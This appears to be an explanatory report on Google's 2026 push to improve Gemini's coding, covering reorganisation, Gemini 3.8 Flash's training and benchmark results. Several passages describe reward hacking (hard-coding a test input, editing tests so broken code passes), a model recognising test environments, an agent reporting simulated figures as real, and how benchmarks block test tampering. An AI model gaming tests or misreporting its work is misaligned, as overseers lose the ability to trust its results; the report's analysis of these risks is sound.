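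Google had tried to fix this by updating the training data in late June, but the results were disappointing, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Three newsrooms connect the delay with coding, but only this source described the failed update. The update would fit Li's inference that Google partly restarted development between the conference and the missed launch, since a company nearly ready to release a model in June would have had little reason to change its training data at the end of the month.

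Investors reacted badly to Bloomberg's report. The Next Web wrote that Alphabet's shares fell more than 3%, while 杨, writing during the day's trading, reported a 4.7% fall. Share prices move throughout the day, so the figures could both be accurate. Cai reports a separate 4% fall on 5 August, when Google announced that Hassabis was stepping aside.

Google told Bloomberg it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and keeping them cost-effective. It was testing 3.5 Pro and an upgraded Flash with partners. In August, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that Pro was still in testing and DeepMind was already working on the next generation.

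In early September, Shao reported in Fortune, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, that Google had discarded its candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash, which had kept getting better while Pro was late. A Pro model costs more to run, and by the end of August customers could already buy Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a Pro model that was only slightly better would have been hard to sell.

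## What did Google change in order to catch up?

Google was reorganizing its coding work in April 2026, two months before it missed the first date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. It formed a team to improve Gemini's programming, pressed its engineers to use agents, and relied more on models trained on its private code. In August it also changed DeepMind's leadership.

### The strike team

In April, The Information reported that DeepMind had formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to work on coding. Its leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, had previously run pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text before it practises particular tasks. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* says the team focuses on long-horizon tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, which require a model to read files and work out what the user wants.

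Small weaknesses matter much more in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish a five-step task about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a 100-step task only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). Getting 99.5% of steps right would raise those rates to 98% and 61%. Real agents recover from some errors, as the one fixing the discount bug did, so their success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer. But a model can still seem fine on small edits and be far behind on a large feature.

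Nearly all the coverage of the team is based on The Information's reporting. McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* attributes Borgeaud's role to three of The Information's sources, but attributes the direct involvement of Sergey Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, to only one. Bloomberg also did some original reporting. According to The Star, a former Google employee confirmed that the team existed, and another person said that John Jumper was also working on coding.

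By June, Google was reorganizing the team, which had begun as a short-term group, and giving it a formal structure. The Information reported that the company wanted the team to change how Google trained its models, and to improve them at coding and other office work, such as creating presentations. In widening the team's scope, Google was following Anthropic and OpenAI, which were extending their coding tools to other business work. The new training approach is less encouraging, since a company seldom changes its method after a couple of months if the first one is going well.

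### Brin's memo and the self-improvement argument

Brin told staff in an internal memo that Google "must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and turn its models into "primary developers" of code. Agentic execution means completing a task rather than advising on it, and a primary developer writes the code for a person to review.

Brin also wrote in the memo that the engineers working on Gemini "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex jobs with several steps, according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*. Some of the teams building Gemini were using Claude Code at the time. Under Brin's order, the people best able to fix Gemini's faults would have encountered them in their own work.

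Brin had no executive title, but as a co-founder he could influence where resources went. One person told Cai that he had used this power to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Brin told employees that stronger coding was a step towards it. Spelled out in full, his argument needs four steps:

1. With better training, Gemini becomes an agent that can complete long programming tasks with little help.
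2. Much of the work of building an AI model is programming, so the agent can do a large part of it.
3. Together with AI that handles mathematics and experiments, the agent takes over much of the work of AI researchers and engineers.
4. Google then builds a better model sooner, that model speeds up the work further, and the cycle continues.

Good evidence already existed for the first step. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said in January that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was written using AI, according to McNamee. The second step is plausible because preparing data, training models and testing them all require a lot of software. The third is harder because an agent can't use a test to find out which experiment is worth running.

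The fourth step is the least supported, because faster programming doesn't necessarily speed up everything else. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, with five spent on programming and seven on training runs, experiments and decisions. If an agent makes the programming five times faster, the total falls to eight months. If the next agent makes it ten times faster than it was originally, the total falls only to seven and a half. Even instant programming would leave seven months, so all the improvements after the first could save at most one more month.

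The cycle continues only if AI also shortens those seven months. It could do this by finding training methods that need less computing power or by running fewer wasted experiments. But Google's researchers were already waiting for chips, and an agent that proposes ten times as many experiments makes the queue longer. In April a Google spokesperson said that its internal tools were "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development", but gave no figures for how much time they saved.

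### Training on private code

The Information's sources also said that Google was relying more on models trained on its internal code. A reply posted on Google's behalf on 13 April, which Willison quoted, had already mentioned "custom models" for its staff. Google had once restricted the use of Gemini on its code for fear that the code would end up in the training data, but it was now training models on that code and keeping them inside the company.

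Google's code is very different from the public code that companies typically use to train coding agents. If an engineer asks an agent to write code that saves a customer's address, a model trained on public code will probably use a popular open-source library, but the right choice at Google may be an in-house library with its own rules, which the model has never seen. The harness can search for examples, but each search adds steps and tokens, and the model has to know what to search for. A model trained on Google's code would be more likely to start with the right library. It would also learn some bad practices, since any old codebase contains plenty of code that nobody would write today.

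According to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, these models reportedly can't be released because they contain trade secrets. Google couldn't easily remove the secrets after training, because training gradually changes a huge set of numbers inside the model and leaves no file of private code to delete.

Both heise and McNamee report that the internal models could still help Google build better public ones. Most simply, Google's engineers could use them to write Gemini's training and testing software faster. Researchers could also test training methods on private code and apply the successful ones to public code. For example, if turning old bug fixes into practice tasks works well on Google's codebase, it should also work on open-source projects, and using the method there wouldn't reveal Google's code. Training a public model on the internal models' answers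 would be riskier, because the answers might contain private code.

If models trained on Google's code can't be released, then Gemini 3.8 Flash probably wasn't trained on it. That makes familiarity with the code a less likely reason that the engineers reportedly preferred Skimaki to Claude Opus. The build in Jetski could have differed from the public one, but nobody has reported that it did.

### Ranking teams by their use of Jetski

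The Decoder reports that Google tracked how much its engineers used Jetski and ranked teams by usage. AI use also counted in performance reviews. Some teams outside DeepMind made engineers attend AI training sessions, and Android Authority adds that Google required AI use for certain tasks.

Google had a reason to push its engineers to adopt AI coding. Bloomberg's sources were more concerned about engineers who were struggling to adopt it at all than about those who preferred Claude Code. In February, Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, had said that AI wrote about half of the company's code.

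The ranking measures use, which is easy to count but is not what Google wanted. The Decoder compares it to Meta's ranking, which counts tokens. In the earlier example of an agent that resends its growing history, ten calls processed 190,000 tokens, and twenty would process 580,000. If Google also counted tokens, an engineer whose agent made twenty calls without fixing a bug would score about three times as high as one whose agent fixed it in ten.

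Counting sessions instead of tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because an engineer could split one job into five sessions. The session in which Jetski reported simulated figures as if they were real would also have counted as use, though it wasted the time of the employee who had to find out where the numbers came from. Use can be inflated even when nobody is cheating, since an engineer with a review coming up might ask an agent to make a change that would take 30 seconds by hand.

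A usage target can be sensible at first, since people rarely get good at a tool they don't use, and a ranking gives reluctant teams a reason to start. Brin's order improved on a simple count by specifying hard tasks. Google could also have counted only changes that a colleague accepted and that were still in the code a month later, but neither The Decoder nor Android Authority mentions such a check.

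Because Google ranks its teams by use, its count of 40,000 weekly agent users is weak evidence that engineers find the tool helpful.

### One platform for the internal tools

Kavukcuoglu was also working with Google's main engineering team to unite the company's internal coding tools under Antigravity, which came out of the 2025 Windsurf deal.

Merging the tools should make each improvement more widely useful. If five teams each maintain a harness, a better file search in one doesn't improve the other four, and records of agent failures are scattered across all five. With a single harness, Google could also train and test Gemini with the same tools its engineers and customers would use.

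Google can still lose people after buying their team. It had also paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his startup Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June.

The merger was due in the spring, but the tool was still called Jetski in September accounts of Skimaki, so either the merger was unfinished or the old name was still in use. But by mid-September, Google's engineers could reportedly use Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, which suggests that Antigravity had become a common platform inside the company.

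### How far did people and chips move to coding?

Google gave coding more attention in 2026. Bloomberg reported in April that DeepMind was devoting more resources to it, and in August a DeepMind engineer told Nolan that coding was in "big focus" there. The engineer said Google usually responded to underperformance with a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

It is much less clear how many people moved. Most visibly, DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind confirmed that it had reassigned most of the original authors, some of them to Gemini projects, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. But others went to nuclear fusion, genomics or drug discovery, and a Gemini project isn't necessarily a coding project. A spokesperson also told Scientific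 American that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). Jumper is the only AlphaFold scientist whom Bloomberg's April report identified as working on coding, and he left within about two months.

There is even less evidence that Google gave coding more chips. Google pledged to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026 on capital projects to support its AI plans, but those projects also serve its cloud customers and consumer products. OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free computing power for training and running other models, while Google announced no comparable cut to free computing power for coding.

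The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Gemini and Google Cloud had competed for computing power and that Cloud had won, according to *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026). SemiAnalysis also thought that Google lacked the conviction to pursue recursive self-improvement, which is hard to reconcile with Brin's campaign for it.

One of Cai's sources said that leaders in Cloud expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease their tensions with DeepMind over chips. They might have expected a larger share of the chips for their customers, which would support SemiAnalysis's account, or just fewer arguments. Without figures for how Google divided its chips, it isn't possible to tell whether coding gained computing power overall.

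### The August change at DeepMind

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would concentrate on long-term strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and on uses of AI in science. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the change the biggest overhaul of AI executives since OpenAI briefly ousted Sam Altman in 2023.

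Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. His job covers Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to the announcement quoted by 9to5Google (2026). This put the people who train Gemini and the people who build products for programmers under one executive, though Google Cloud and Android remained separate.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, left at the same time. He was starting a company, Discovery Loop, to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined him, and Alphabet invested. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's original technical co-leads. With Shazeer already gone, Kavukcuoglu was the only co-lead left, according to The Straits Times'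 *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

Who ran Gemini changed less than the new titles suggest. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. He had also moved from London to Google's headquarters in California, and Borgeaud made the same move. Bloomberg reported that having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, so bringing the leaders together may have helped more than the new titles did.

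SemiAnalysis argued that Dean and the others would never have left if they had confidence in Gemini 4 Pro, and put Google's chance of regaining the lead at practically zero. But Dean suggested another reason for leaving when he told the New York Times that a company outside Google could make decisions that weren't in its purest financial interest. Cai's interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development also pointed to a reorganization meant to help Google regain the lead.

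DeepMind was still growing, but it was losing experienced people to Anthropic, the company it most needed to catch in coding. According to figures from the research firm Zeki, published by Fortune (2026), DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1. A quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, more than to any other company.

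### Which changes can be linked to Gemini 3.8 Flash?

Jetski has the clearest connection to 3.8 Flash, since Google's engineers reportedly tried the model there before its release, but this links the tool to testing, not training. Engineers who used Jetski every day may have reported faults that the model's developers then fixed, and the pressure to use it may have led to more of these reports, but there is no direct evidence of either. Customers could use 3.8 Flash in Antigravity from the first day, which made the model easier to get but no better at coding.

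The coding team is a more likely cause of better code, though the case for it rests on timing and a shared aim. Google formed the team by April, gave it a new approach to training around June, and released a stronger coding model in September. The reports about Borgeaud's team came out before 3.8 Flash and don't connect it with any particular release.

Even the timing is weak evidence that the August change helped. Much of the work on 3.8 Flash was probably already under way when Google announced the change, four weeks before releasing the model, and Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of Gemini throughout. The training loops that Google announced with the model are better evidence of how it was made than the company's management structure.

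## How was Gemini 3.8 Flash built, and why did a small model come first?

Google began releasing a new Flash model every three weeks in the summer of 2026. Before that, about nine weeks passed between Gemini 3.5 Flash in May and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July. Google released three cheaper models that day but gave no new date for its flagship, according to Reuters' *Google updates lightweight Gemini models, but flagship still delayed* (2026).

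| Model | Release in 2026 | Built on | What Google promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May | Gemini 3 Flash | Adjustable thinking levels |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fewer tokens for the same work |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August, three weeks after 3.6 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Better coding at half the original 3.6 price |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Long coding tasks and independent agents |

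### What Google disclosed about the training

Google has published very little about how it trained 3.8 Flash. For architecture, training data and hardware, the model card refers readers to the previous card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). That card refers them to the one before it, and the references continue back through 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November.

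Gemini 3 Pro is a "mixture of experts". It contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can be very large without a matching rise in the computation each token needs. Google trained it on public web pages, code, images, audio and video, along with licensed data, data from users of Google's products, AI-generated material, and data that Google generates in its own business or gets from its workforce. That last category is broad enough to include records of engineers using Jetski, but Google doesn't mention any.

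The November 2025 model card can't fully describe how 3.8 Flash was trained, because some of the model's knowledge dates from as late as March 2026. Google must have added newer data at some point, but its July summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) describes the later stages of training in the same general terms as the old card.

It is also unclear what Google means by calling one model "based on" another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* says that Gemini 3 Flash is based on the larger Gemini 3 Pro, so Google can't have made it just by training the same network for longer. It may have used distillation, a common method in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's answers. For 3.8 Flash, Google more probably continued training the 3.6 Flash network, because it had so little time between the two models.

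### Why a small model is quicker to revise

Three weeks is very short for a new pre-training run, so the August and September updates probably came from post-training, which improves a pre-trained model with example answers and reinforcement learning. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* credits that model's gains to developer feedback and "algorithmic innovations" but doesn't name the innovations.

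People cited by the Wall Street Journal said that Flash models take less computing capacity to modify, as Shao reported, so several research teams can test different approaches in parallel. Suppose an experiment uses 4 units of computing power on a Flash model and 20 on a Pro model. With 100 units, researchers can try 25 ideas on Flash but five on Pro. If each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 93% on Flash (1 − 0.9²⁵) and about 41% on Pro (1 − 0.9⁵). The real advantage would be smaller if the teams' ideas were similar, and some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one.

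APPSO, a Chinese technology outlet, compared Flash to the fast development branch of a software project, where new methods appear first. This comparison is partly APPSO's own inference, but it fits what the Journal's sources said. APPSO also reported that Google had increased its investment in post-training and hired Barret Zoph, who had led post-training at OpenAI, as a vice president of research.

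Google also had commercial reasons to improve Flash. By July, other companies' software was sending and receiving about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's model APIs, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to a transcript from AllMind. Google was already short of chips, so a model that needed less computing per token let it serve more customers. Price also mattered to those customers. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) linked the July releases to a surge in the use of open models, which companies can run themselves, often for less money.

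Even so, Flash was Google's best coding model in September only because 3.5 Pro had not arrived. Post-training also has limits. Pichai acknowledged in July that to catch up, Google needed a more capable base model, which comes from pre-training, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*.

### How reinforcement learning improves coding

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning, and its model card mentions data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The card doesn't describe any training on programming tasks, though Google very likely did some. Google hasn't published its procedure for 3.8 Flash, so the one below is general industry practice, with the earlier discount-code bug as the training task.

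1. **Task:** Developers take a copy of the shop's code from before the fix and use the customer's complaint as the request.
2. **Attempt:** The model tries to fix the bug several times, perhaps eight, each time in a fresh copy of the code. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
3. **Tests:** A program checks each result, for example by entering a code in small letters and then leaving the box empty.
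4. **Reward:** An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
5. **Update:** Training software adjusts the model so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely. The process then repeats with other tasks.

In one common method, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group:

Δθ ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

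Here θ is the set of numbers inside the model, rᵢ is an attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇ log p(attemptᵢ) is the change to θ that would make that attempt more likely. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure has a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the task doesn't change the model. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will include a success only about 8% of the time, so developers need hard tasks that the model can already solve some of the time.

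Code suits this method because tests take few resources and a computer can run them without a person. The histories of open-source projects also contain huge numbers of old bugs, many with a fix and a test attached. A legal memo has no such test, so a person has to judge its quality. Long programming tasks are harder to learn from than short ones because a single score after 100 steps doesn't identify which step went wrong.

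The tests can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the only test for lowercase letters enters the code "summer10". The model could add a line that gives a discount for exactly that text, and the test would pass even though the bug remained for every other lowercase code. The update would then make such cheating more likely. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists other forms, such as exploiting a bug in the tests or changing a test so that broken code passes.

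Developers can reduce the problem by hiding some tests and preventing the agent from editing any of them. But a model may also learn to recognize when it is being tested. Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash could tell when it was in a testing environment, although it couldn't get around the restrictions there. Google hasn't reported whether or how often 3.8 Flash cheated on its practice tasks.

### What were Google's "agentic loops"?

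Google wrote at the launch that long-running agentic loops, "designed to recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models", had further accelerated both versions of Gemini 3.8. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the release "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

In September, Google claimed that self-improvement loops had refined Gemini itself, which Shao noted was a more direct claim than it had made before. In May, Google had used the term "self-improvement loop" for two agents that built and played a game, and in August it had described three agents helping to train a robotics model.

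A loop like this could begin with an agent that runs the current model on a set of tasks and sorts its failures. If the model often fails to check for empty input, a second agent could write practice tasks that target that fault, or change the training code. The system would train a trial version, test it on tasks neither agent had seen, and keep the change if the score rose. Then it would start again from the improved version. Google hasn't confirmed any of these steps.

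Simpler loops have already produced gains. Schmid describes autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some training code, trains a model for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model improves. After about 700 experiments, the agent had found about 20 changes that carried over to a larger test, where they cut a training run from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Google's AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. If that piece had taken up 5% of the training time, the whole run would have been only about 1% shorter.

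Google left out the most important details about its loops:

- how much of the work AI did
- which changes a person had to approve
- how much better 3.8 Flash was because of them.

Anthropic has published at least one such figure. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites the company's statement that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the Claude Code preview. That is more than Google disclosed, though it doesn't measure how much Claude improved as a result.

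Whether Yao was right depends partly on what RSI means. Willison defines it loosely, as AI systems helping to train their successors, and Google's loops would meet that definition. Under Schmid's stricter definition, a system must also get better at making further improvements and be able to raise the standard by which it is judged without learning to cheat. He knows of no public system that does this. Google has published nothing to show that its loops do either, and "recursively" in its announcement may mean little more than "repeatedly".

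To improve itself unaided, a system would have to choose what to work on, design its own tests, run the training and decide when the result was good enough. Google's safety assessment suggests its models were far from this in August. Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't chain them into a full research workflow without human intervention. The 3.8 card reports no material increase over 3.7 in the areas this assessment covers. Google might have run the loops with a stronger unreleased model, but people were very probably still doing much of the research.

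The scores don't show a sudden jump from the loops. Flash's DeepSWE score rose about 16 points from 3.6 to 3.7 and about nine from 3.7 to 3.8, but Google credited loops with refining the model only for 3.8. Gains may get harder as scores rise, and Google could have used loops earlier without announcing them. To measure their effect, Google would need to train two versions with the same computing power, one with the loops and one without.

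Yao's claim of a "giant leap" therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The loops may still have been useful, and they fit Brin's plan to use better coding models to build better AI.

### Did cybersecurity training improve general coding?

Google also attributed the coding and reasoning gains partly to "rigorous training" in cybersecurity. This is plausible because finding a security flaw uses many of the same skills as fixing an ordinary bug. Suppose the online shop copies whatever a customer types in the discount box directly into a database command. An attacker could type part of a command there and read other customers' addresses. To find the flaw, an agent has to follow the text from the web page through several files to the database and notice that no code checks it on the way.

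The repair also gives a clear training signal. A program can retry the attack to see whether it succeeds, then run the shop's usual tests to see whether valid discount codes still work. An agent that disabled the box would stop the attack but fail the second check. These checks are stricter than those in many ordinary coding tasks, where the tests may cover only what the original programmer thought of.

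However, Google didn't publish a comparison with a version that had no cybersecurity training, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In the model card, Google reported no material increase in severe cybersecurity risk over 3.7 Flash. That is consistent with the launch post, because the assessment covers dangerous help to attackers, which need not increase when a model gets better at repairs.

The Cyber variant has looser safeguards on security work because defenders often need the same help an attacker would want. Google therefore restricts it to approved governments, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers through its Fairwind Program. The variant follows a July model that *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented as an affordable response to AI agents finding flaws faster than defenders could fix them. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built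 for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the new variant found a flaw that had been in Chrome for 13 years.

### A model that "works harder"

Google described 3.8 Flash's extra steps and tool calls as a core design choice. The model also checks its work along the way, according to Google's developer documentation, *Tính năng mới trong Gemini 3.8 Flash*. When fixing the discount bug, it might run the tests after each edit instead of once at the end, then search for other pages that accept the same codes.

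This can improve results without adding to the model's knowledge. Suppose an agent's first version is right 70% of the time, extra checks catch 80% of the faulty versions, and the agent repairs half of those caught. Its success rate rises to 0.70 + (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50), or 82%. Google Cloud's results fit this explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored nine points higher than 3.7 Flash on command-line tasks but no higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

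Reinforcement learning may have encouraged the habit. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, a passing attempt that uses three times as many tokens earns the same reward, and checking the work makes a pass more likely. Developers can reduce the reward for each extra token, but Google hasn't disclosed whether it did.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's use of extra tokens was a change from July, when Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* promoted 3.6 Flash as using 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor. The extra tokens make tasks more expensive, so Google kept 3.7 Flash available and suggested lower effort for everyday work. That is sensible, since simple edits such as renaming a button don't need repeated checks.

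### Safeguards and known limits

The standard 3.8 Flash has safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google also reported a large improvement in resistance to prompt injection, as measured by the security company Gray Swan. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. This matters for coding agents because they read a lot of text from strangers and can run commands.

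Google's model card still lists made-up information and occasional slowness or timeouts among the model's limits. Google is also still working on the model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. In automated tests, the measure of unsafe answers across languages was 5.4 percentage points worse than for 3.7 Flash. Google's reviewers checked the flagged answers and found that the overwhelming majority were false alarms or not serious.

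The fast release schedule also affected how Google assessed severe risks. Google tested 3.7 Flash against the thresholds in its safety framework, found no material increase in 3.8 Flash's abilities in those areas, and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach the thresholds either. This approach is reasonable for one small revision but would become less reliable over a series of releases, because small increases can add up.

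## How well does it write software compared with Claude and GPT models?

In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash was about as good as Claude Opus 5 at adding features to existing open-source projects. On difficult engineering and scientific work on the command line, Opus completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini did. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Opus on most of the coding tests that Anthropic ran on both.

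| Coding test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 73.7% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 79.2% | 64.6% | 81.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19.1% | 51.8% | 37.3% | 55.8% |

Most of these figures appeared on Google's launch card, which Agentpedia transcribed. Gemini's SWE-bench Pro score comes from Google Cloud. Fable's scores, and the SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus and Sol, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published the day before Gemini 3.8 Flash came out. Different companies ran the tests behind different scores in the table, so a gap of two or three points within a row means very little.

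### DeepSWE: 113 new tasks

DeepSWE is a coding benchmark from Datacurve, a company that builds training data for AI models. Most earlier coding benchmarks reused old changes from public projects, but Datacurve pays programmers to invent new tasks. Many of these programmers maintain the projects they write tasks for, according to *DeepSWE*, a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer (Shi, 2026). The 113 tasks cover 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Most projects supply only one task, so a model gains little from knowing one project well.

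The requests are short compared with the code they require. According to Datacurve, a request averages about 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text, while the task author's own solution averages 668 lines. The agent has to find the relevant files itself, and its solution typically changes seven of them. In Shi's example, the agent has to make a program run a user's function at a set moment, whether the function finishes immediately or takes a while.

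Each agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. It gets the request and a copy of the project, but not the author's solution or the tests. Every model on Datacurve's leaderboard runs in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come mainly from the models.

When the agent finishes, it commits its changes, saving them to the project's version history. Software then copies only those changes into a second, clean container and runs the hidden tests there. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) introduced this separation in June. Before that, an agent could in principle have tampered with the testing software in its own container so that bad code passed. Datacurve also deleted the later parts of each project's history, where an agent might have found a similar change to copy.

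According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, any solution with the correct observable behavior passes the tests, however the agent organizes the code or names its functions. Each attempt is scored only as a pass or a fail, so a solution that does nine-tenths of the job counts as a fail.

A model attempts the full set four times at each effort setting, which makes 452 attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard's data, says that an attempt fails if the model runs out of time or context window, and that faults at the company serving the model aren't counted. A 74% pass rate is about 334 successes in 452 attempts.

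Datacurve chose long tasks, and Shi acknowledges that this leaves too few that involve tracking down a bug or reorganizing existing code. Programmers spend a lot of their time on both. The discount-code bug from the start of this report would be an unusual DeepSWE task, so a good score is mainly evidence of how well a model builds new features.

### What the tie at 74% shows

The result was a big step for Google. In June, Gemini 3.5 Flash had passed 37% of attempts at medium effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed 12% at high effort. Less than three months later, 3.8 Flash matched Opus 5 with both models at their top settings, which are high effort for 3.8 Flash and maximum effort for Opus 5.

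The overlapping error ranges that Shao noted depend on how much a model's pass rate varies from one run of the full set to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model passes 81, 83, 84 and 86 of the 113 tasks in its four runs. The average is 83.5 tasks, or 73.9%, and the standard deviation is 2.08 tasks. A common way to get a 95% range is:

3.18 × 2.08 / √4 ≈ 3.3 tasks, or about ±3 percentage points

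Here 4 is the number of runs, and 3.18 is the standard multiplier for that few runs. Datacurve may use a slightly different formula, but its June ranges were similar in size, from ±1 to ±6 points.

If the Gemini and Opus scores each had a margin of error of ±3 points, the margin for the difference would be √(3² + 3²), or about ±4.2 points. Opus led by 0.3 points, so the true gap on these tasks could be from 4.5 points in Opus's favor to 3.9 in Gemini's. This is good evidence against a large gap, but it doesn't show which model is slightly better.

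One model can be better than another even when their score ranges overlap. For example, scores of 70% ± 3 and 75% ± 3 overlap between 72% and 73%, but the difference between them is 5 points ± 4.2. That range excludes zero, so the second model is probably better.

Repeating the same 113 tasks also can't show how a model would do on different ones. If the tasks were a random sample of all such work, the choice of tasks would add up to about ±8 points of uncertainty to each score. Some of this cancels out when two models attempt the same tasks, but programmers who do other kinds of work should still expect larger differences than the leaderboard's ranges suggest.

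The two models may also succeed at different tasks. Two models that each solve 84 of 113 tasks could each solve up to 29 that the other fails. In *DeepSWE*, Stanford AIMS Lab analyzed 36,289 graded attempts with a statistical model that gives each AI model one ability score and each task one difficulty score. On attempts not used to fit it, the statistical model gave a randomly chosen pass a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single measure of ability therefore explains a good deal of the DeepSWE results, but the models may still have different strengths.

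GPT-5.6 Sol was practically tied with both at 72.7%, a figure that LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* traces to OpenAI's launch table in July.

Fable 5.1 probably isn't clearly behind Gemini on DeepSWE, despite its score of 67.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself, and its runs seem to give lower scores than Datacurve's. LLM Reference lists a July result from Anthropic, most likely for Opus 5, of 68.8% at maximum effort, about five points below the Opus score that Google published. Judged only by Anthropic's runs, Fable would be about level with both Opus and Gemini.

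Anthropic blames some of Fable's failures on the tests. Its staff read the failed attempts and found that Fable had handled some ambiguous requests more thoroughly than necessary, for example by checking inputs and raising errors, and had failed hidden tests written with one particular solution in mind. Datacurve promises to accept any correct behavior, but an ambiguous request may not establish whether raising an error is correct. If a request doesn't mention an empty discount box, one programmer might ignore the empty box and another might show an error message. Both are reasonable, but a test could easily accept only one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation and didn't say how many failures it covers, though the problem it describes is common.

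### Harder work on the command line

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. On version 2.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored about 89%, within a point of one another. On version 4.0, Opus scored 51.8%, Sol 37.3%, GPT-5.6 Terra 23.6% and Gemini 19.1%.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Anthropic describes many of them as close to science or frontier engineering, such as simulating physics, writing formal proofs and making code run faster on graphics chips. Gemini's score is equivalent to about 13 tasks, and Opus's to about 34. When Anthropic ran version 4.0 on its own models, the standard error was at most two points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 33-point gap. The harness may explain some of it, because Opus runs in Claude Code and Sol in Codex on the public leaderboard, but it would need an enormous effect to explain the whole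 gap.

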